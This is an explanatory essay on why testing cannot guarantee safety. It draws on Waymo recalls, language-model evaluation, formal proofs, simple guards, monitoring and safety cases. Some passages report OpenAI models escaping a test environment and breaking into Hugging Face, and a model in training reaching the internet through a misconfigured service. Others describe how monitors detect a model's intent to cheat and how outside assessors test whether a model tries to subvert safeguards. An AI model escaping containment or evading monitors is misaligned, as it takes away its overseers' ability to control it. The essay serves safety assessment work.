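Every driving instructor covers what to do when a school bus stops. In October 2025, US regulators began to investigate Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. By its count, five happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem.

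Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025. For a robotaxi company, a recall usually means a software update and a formal report to the regulator. Violations continued in Austin, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. Federal regulators were still looking into the school-bus reports in May, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026).

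The later violations show that the update didn't cover every situation in which a car must stop for a bus. The update may still have helped, because the cars may have met many more buses than before and passed a smaller share of them. A bus may stand on the far side of a wide road, or unfold its stop sign just as the car draws level, and a fix based on one of these situations may not work in the other. An investigator would need to know the conditions of each pass to tell whether the old failure remained or a related one appeared.

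Flooding followed a similar course. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit and ended up in a creek. The software allowed a car to slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, according to the regulator's report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 cars, and the regulator estimated that all of them had the defect (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). Cars that run the same software share its failure modes, but a repair can also reach all of them quickly.

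Waymo changed its weather restrictions and maps on the day of the incident, but it was still developing the full remedy in May. Such restrictions keep cars away from places that are likely to flood, but they help only where somebody foresees the flood, since they don't improve the car's ability to judge the water in front of it. Recently Heard's *Atlanta Waymos Stuck In Road Flooding Prompt Pause In Operations* reported that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded roads in Atlanta soon after the recall, one with a journalist on board.

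The problem reached San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down before the company suspended service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) described several cars that caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through the water.

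The recall had described the defect as occurring on higher-speed roads, but the November trouble occurred on city streets. Either the description was too narrow or this was a different failure. A car that drives into deep water may need the opposite repair from one that stops in front of the water and blocks the junction, and a test that records only "stuck in a flood" doesn't distinguish between the two.

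New kinds of failure kept appearing. Later in November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had not stayed stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California had already banned the company from the state's freeways, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026).

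### Why a better score can mislead

A suite built from past failures makes the next model look better than it is. Suppose an assistant has a 20% chance of failing in each of 1,000 difficult conversations. In one run it fails about 200 of them, and the team makes those its new suite. The assistant's initial score on this suite is zero because the team included only conversations it had failed. If the team reruns the same assistant, it will pass about 80% of the tests, which looks like a huge improvement even though the assistant hasn't changed.

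OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran the two new test sets on the August model retrospectively instead of assuming that the model would fail them all. But OpenAI had built the tests around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and a new model may have different weaknesses. The old model's low score therefore exaggerates the progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this for a set of prompts that attackers had designed to get past earlier models' refusals, calling those models' lower scores on the set "expected".

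A repaired system can also *overfit*, meaning that it learns the particular tests instead of the behaviour they represent. For example, the chat assistant might learn to refuse whenever "story" and "sad" occur together. It would then pass the 40 visible conversations but fail when a user writes "screenplay" instead of "story".

Held-back tests detect this only if they don't influence the repair. Suppose developers never see the 20 held-back conversations but try 20 repairs and keep the one that passes the most. If every repair has a 50% chance of passing each conversation, the average repair will pass ten, but the best of the 20 will pass about 14 by luck alone. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in the same set from an attacker program it had not used to generate training data. This is a good safeguard against memorised attacks, though a third attacker may work quite differently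 from both.

Even without overfitting, rules that score well on one subject may do poorly on another. The fixed rules that Yang tested alongside AI judges missed 6.1% of the harmful actions in a group whose failures the developers had used to patch them, but 52.9% in an outside group. The patches explain little of this gap. When Yang compared the rules before and after patching, he traced the difference in joint results on the patched group to a single harmful action. The more likely reason is that the outside group concerned cloud services and other areas that the rules had never targeted.

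An extra rule pack for cloud services improved the rule layer but added nothing to Yang's stack. Its writers hadn't consulted the outside group, so its success there was genuine. The pack cut the rule layer's misses on all 560 harmful actions by 20%, from 78 to 62. But all four judges already caught each of the 15 actions in the outside group that the pack newly stopped.

The extra rules might still help if a judge goes out of service. But to reduce the joint miss rate, a team should start from cases that got past every layer, which are much rarer than failures of a single layer.

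Repairs can also break behaviour that used to work. SFist suggests that Waymo's flood defect was an overcorrection, because earlier versions had sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles. It provides a video of the old behaviour but no evidence of what the engineers intended. Whether or not SFist is right, a car that is more willing to drive through shallow water will sometimes misjudge deep water, so puddles and floods should be tested together.

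OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. On a benchmark of health conversations, the new model did 10.1% worse than its predecessor at judging emergencies, especially at deciding when to ask for more information before sending someone to a doctor. A team that tested only for caveats would have missed this decline. OpenAI doesn't say whether the change in style caused it.

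OpenAI checked for such side effects directly when it made a later repair. It gave the model summaries of safety-related context so that the model could recognise a risk that builds up over many messages. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's measure of safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors, and a wrong summary could cause a new failure.

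### Estimating what remains undiscovered

After many rounds of repair, a team will want to know how much it still has to find. The fish-in-a-lake method in the previous section estimates the number of undiscovered failure modes, and the *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

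Suppose the assistant's team has recorded 50 failures and sorted them by kind:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| A | 20 |
| B | 12 |
| C | 8 |
| D | 4 |
| Six other kinds | 1 each |

Let *N* be the number of recorded failures and *N*₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. Then:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N* = 6/50 = 12%

If the 50 failures had arrived in a random order, the last one would have been new only if its kind occurs once in the whole record. A failure of kind A, for example, would not have been new, because the team would already have seen 19 like it. Six of the 50 failures are the only one of their kind, so the chance that the last failure was new is 6 in 50. The next failure should be about as likely to be new.

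The estimate is more useful when combined with a failure rate. If one conversation in 10,000 fails, and about 12% of failures are of unknown kinds, then about one conversation in 83,000 fails in a way the team has never seen. At a billion conversations a day, that is about 12,000 such failures a day. Because the count includes only six kinds, the true share could easily be 5% or 20%, so the 12,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

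The estimate depends on what the team counts as one kind of failure. If the team counted the same failure in Hindi and in Swahili as two kinds, more kinds would be seen only once and the estimate would rise. The team should therefore fix its categories before it counts, preferably basing them on causes that a single repair would remove.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that the next one comes from the same source as the previous ones. Failures are not independent when one event causes many of them, as the power cut in San Francisco did. If 300 cars get stuck for the same reason in one evening, they should count as one event.

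The failure record describes the system as it was before any repairs. If the team perfectly repairs all ten known kinds of failure, the failure rate falls by about 88%, but the chance that the next failure is of a new kind rises from 12% to 100%, because only unknown kinds remain. A repair may also introduce kinds of failure that the old system never had, and the old record contains no information about them.

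An adversary can distort the estimate in either direction. Repeating a single successful attack 950 times brings the record to 1,000 failures and lowers the estimate to 0.6%, without making unknown attacks any rarer. An adversary who knows which attacks the team has blocked will look for a new kind every time.

A list of recalls is equally unsuitable. Waymo recalled its software in 2024 after two of its cars hit a truck being towed, and in 2025 after minor crashes with obstacles in the road. Later recalls concerned school buses, floods, closed lanes and police signals. Six recalls with six causes would give an estimate of 100%. But a recall normally covers all known incidents with the same cause, so repeats disappear from the list and the estimate is little evidence about Waymo's cars. The calculation needs the individual incidents, including those the company considered too minor for a recall.

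## What can be guaranteed by means other than testing?

When tests can't cover every situation, safety engineers reduce the number of possible situations or prove that a certain failure can't happen in any of them. Either method can give a much stronger guarantee than a clean test record, but the guarantee depends on assumptions that someone has to check separately.

### Restricting what the system may do

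An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a system is built for, such as dry city streets for a driverless car. A developer can also restrict the actions the system may take. If the restrictions are tight enough, complete testing becomes possible.

Suppose the chat assistant now responds to questions about maximum doses by opening a form instead of answering in its own words. The user picks one of 50 medicines, one of four age groups, one of three levels of kidney function, and whether they are pregnant, which gives 50 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 combinations. The program always shows the same table entry for the same combination, so each needs only one check. A pharmacist who needs two minutes per entry can check them all in 40 hours. The form then never shows a wrong dose, provided that the pharmacist made no mistakes and nobody changes the program or the table afterwards.

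Small additions can undo this. If the program takes the user's previous query into account, the testers have 1,200², or 1.44 million, pairs of queries to check. If the form gains a free-text box, they can't check every possible input.

A correct form can also do harm if the system opens it for the wrong user. If the language model misclassifies a user in crisis as someone with a headache, the form shows that person exactly where the danger begins. The 1,200 checks don't cover the decision to open the form, which a learned system makes from free text. Conditions can change too. If a road floods while a driverless car is on it, the car is outside its domain without crossing any boundary.

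Sometimes the boundary has gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then removed many of the connections that a model in training might use to reach the internet, but kept some for logging, authentication and measurements. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, AI agents that OpenAI set to attack these services found weaknesses in almost every one. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured service for looking up web addresses, and that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI now trains them without live internet access. This boundary is simpler to check than a list of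 permitted connections, but it rules out training tasks that need the live web.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof can show that a program has a property for every possible input. Suppose a small checker compares any dose in an assistant's draft answer with a limit, blocks the answer if the dose is greater than the limit, and releases it otherwise. Every dose is either greater than the limit or not, so a proof that covers these two cases covers infinitely many doses.

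A proof of a program's correctness applies to a mathematical model of the program and to a written specification. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) point out in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that even a correct proof concerns abstract entities, not physical objects. It can show that the code meets its stated requirements, but not that the computer running the code will do what its users need.

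The dose checker could fail in this way. Computers use a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and checking whether this value is greater than the limit returns false, so if an earlier step produces it, the checker releases the answer. A proof about ordinary numbers would not reveal the fault because its model doesn't include this value. A more detailed model would reveal it, but might not reveal that the draft gave the dose in grams while the checker assumed milligrams.

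The specification can also be incomplete. In the hazard analysis of the review queue, a late approval made "Yes, that is safe" appear below the wrong question. Engineers could require that the system show an answer only if the user has sent nothing since asking the question. A program called a *model checker* could then go through every state that a model of the queue can reach and prove that the requirement always holds. But a queue that never releases an answer also meets this requirement. To protect a user who has taken an overdose, the engineers must also think to add another requirement, such as a reply to every message within a minute.

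Bertolino and Strigini describe two situations in which a program could plausibly be more than 90% likely to be free of dangerous faults. In one, the program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines of code that people have checked thoroughly. In the other, the claim concerns only a narrow kind of failure that someone has proved can't happen. A word processor has no realistic chance of being free of faults.

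They still recommend realistic tests, because a 99% chance that a program is perfect doesn't indicate how badly it behaves in the remaining 1% of cases. The first Space Shuttle software delivered had a fault with a more than 1% chance of causing an error at each start, which is frequent enough for testers to find.

A claim that a program is perfect also applies only to the setting in which the program will run. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. For example, the number conversion that failed and destroyed an Ariane 5 had worked on the slower Ariane 4.

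### Why large neural networks resist proof

Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a simple formula, but *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Verification programs can rule out most patterns without examining them one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 300-unit networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of units or more and reuses them for every word.

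The other obstacle is writing the specification, and more computing power wouldn't remove it. For the aircraft networks, the researchers could specify the required behavior in distances, angles and speeds. For example, if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that no action is needed. Nobody knows how to write "this answer will not harm the person who reads it" in such terms. Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that no small change to one particular input alters a classifier's output, but a harmful request can be worded in ways that are not small changes to any input covered by the proof.

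Some researchers have proposed "Guaranteed Safe AI", which Bloomfield and Rushby called speculative in June 2025. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training its most advanced models rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. All three are ways to manage a network without proof of how it will behave.

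### A simple checker next to a complex system

A component small enough to be proved correct can still support a claim about a larger system. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor by itself. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that they contain no faults, so the requirement was that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and it may have no design faults.

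Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could cause a critical failure. Then:

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ *p*A × *p*B

It would be wrong to multiply the two channels' failure rates, because a demand that is difficult for one is more likely to be difficult for the other. But *p*B is not a failure rate, and this makes the multiplication legitimate:

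1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. The simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. The system's failure probability is therefore at most the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
3. The simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, whatever demand arrives. Learning that it has one doesn't make a difficult demand more likely, so the complex channel's failure probability is still *p*A.

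The product is an upper bound because it rests on the assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. An imperfect channel may have a fault that rarely causes it to fail.

Suppose *p*A, the complex channel's chance of failing on a demand, is 1 in 1,000, and experts put the chance of a fault in the simple channel at 1%. The chance that the whole system fails on a demand is then at most 1 in 100,000. Over 30 years with two demands a year, the chance of a failure falls from about 6% with the complex channel alone to at most 0.06% with both. Confirming the 1 in 100,000 figure by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 random demands without a failure, but 3,000 are enough to support the 1 in 1,000 figure for the complex channel.

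The table shows how the benefit depends on the simple channel. The values of *p*B are invented.

| Second channel | *p*B | Bound on system failure if *p*A is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired device that experts have analysed thoroughly | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Short program without a proof | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Language model | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

A second language model may still catch many of the first one's errors, but this argument gives it no credit.

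The weak point is the value of *p*B. The track-record formula gives an expected 99% chance of perfection only after 98 similar projects have all turned out perfect. Bertolino and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such statistics, even for the kinds of program where perfection is plausible. In practice, *p*B is likely to be an expert's judgement.

The two probabilities may also be uncertain for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the engineers misunderstood which reactor states are dangerous and built both channels on that misunderstanding. In the worst case, both channels then fail on every demand, which adds 1 in 10,000 to the bound and makes it about 11 times as large. Littlewood and Rushby treat such shared doubt separately and show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for it by estimating only three quantities.

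The channels must also actually be separate, because two different channels offer little protection if both receive the same wrong reading. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which software misjudged false spikes in a sensor's data. The aircraft had no independent backup for that software.

A channel that can act alone can also act when it shouldn't. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive but usually safe, whereas an aircraft monitor that wrongly takes over from a working system may cause an accident. Littlewood and Rushby therefore analyse wrong activations as well.

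### Where simple guards run out

Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding AI with simpler guards. Engineers used similar methods when they put purchased software of unknown quality into critical systems. The alternative is to make the AI itself trustworthy through training, internal guardrails and examination, and they accept that most real systems need some of both.

The approach works well when someone can define the harm exactly. Suppose an AI agent proposes commands, and a small program rejects any command that would delete a file outside one folder. If the program is correct and the agent has no other way to reach the files, the agent cannot delete any file outside the folder, however badly it behaves.

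A guard needs a definite requirement to recognise an error. The dose checker's comparison of two numbers is easy to prove correct, but the checker first has to find the dose in the sentence. "Take half the packet" doesn't give a number of milligrams, so the checker would have to understand language to recognise it as a dose, and it would then no longer be simple. Deciding whether a story about a desperate heroine encourages a desperate reader is harder still. A guard in a driverless car has the same difficulty recognising other vehicles.

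For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby propose nesting the guards. A guard that uses AI would have a simpler guard around it, and so on until the last guard is conventional software. To reduce the trust placed in learned perception, they also suggest using different methods side by side and dividing the operating domain into small parts, which they call "micro-ODDs".

In the chat assistant, the last guard could be a program that shows a crisis line's number whenever a message contains one of 200 listed phrases. Engineers could prove that the program does this, but not that the list includes what a desperate person will write or that the rest of the answer is any good. The approach therefore gives its strongest guarantees for agents, whose worst actions often pass through a few controllable points, and much weaker ones for conversation, where the harm comes from the words themselves.

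### Limiting the harm from failures nobody foresaw

A developer who can't rule out a failure can still reduce the number of people it affects. In a *staged release*, a few users get the new version first. Take the combination of conditions that occurs once in 10 million conversations and always makes the assistant fail. At a billion conversations a day, a full release would cause about 700 failures in the first week, while a release to 1% of traffic would cause about seven. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of being reported, there is still a 25% chance that the team hears of none and extends the release to everyone.

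A small release also can't reveal a failure that happens only at large scale. One per cent of Waymo's fleet would not have filled the queue for remote agents.

According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before outsiders get it. Early on, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As a model gains more access, the model's alignment and the controls on the wider system matter more.

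Monitoring limits harm only if it is fast enough. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI can halt its research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, as IT之家 reported. Nearly all the delay is therefore in noticing and deciding, which can take an hour under these targets, enough time for an agent that takes one action per second to take 3,600.

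The monitor also depends partly on what the model reveals. OpenAI explains that a model is easier to monitor when it writes out its intention to cheat than when it doesn't, and has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and objected to relying on this kind of learning from release. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI companies should work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Whether he is right depends on the harm. A developer can withdraw an assistant that recommends closed restaurants with little harm done, but withdrawing one that describes a lethal dose doesn't protect a user who has already read the answer. Bloomfield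 and Rushby similarly recommend recovery where some failures are acceptable, and exclude systems whose failures would be irreversible.

### Safety cases

None of these methods is enough alone, so someone has to explain how they fit together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the assistant's dose form, part of one might look like this:

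| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry in the form is correct | A pharmacist checked all 1,200 | The pharmacist and the table's author may have used the same faulty reference book |
| The assistant never states an excessive dose outside the form | Proof that the checker blocks any dose above the limit | The checker may not recognise a dose written in words |
| The assistant doesn't open the form for users in crisis | 3,000 clean tests, which put the failure rate below 0.1% | Real users in crisis may write differently from the test users |

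The table makes it easier to see that the second claim is much weaker than the word "proof" suggests.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further in one respect, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process.

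An old criticism of safety cases is that they encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson has argued that an engineer whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades.

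OpenAI's guidelines call for a dissenting report once a safety case is complete, according to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another team member looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently and writes the report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Staff must be ready to pause all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case.

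A dissenter has a reason to search for what the authors would rather not find, so a dissenting report should help. But a dissenter from the same company may share the authors' assumptions and may also hesitate to embarrass colleagues. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, one of them a former co-lead of its safety case programme, wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni call the freedom to disagree and to consult outside experts a safety mechanism itself. They give one side of a dispute, but if they are right that colleagues are afraid to speak, a written dissent is worth less.

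In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called the guidelines a good list to aspire to but doubted that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about their "enumeration pattern", presumably because a list of risks can't include those nobody has thought of. He wanted a model's attempt to do something forbidden to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give OpenAI a record of near misses as well as failures.

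Outside assessors are another remedy. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them access to such things as unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will test four claims that a safety case might contain:

- training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' safeguards;
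- demanding tests don't provoke it to try;
- it hasn't tried during internal use;
- if it planned to, the reasoning behind the plan would be detectable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes these terms and welcomes the assessments, but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

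On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that every company show that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They would set the thresholds partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have.
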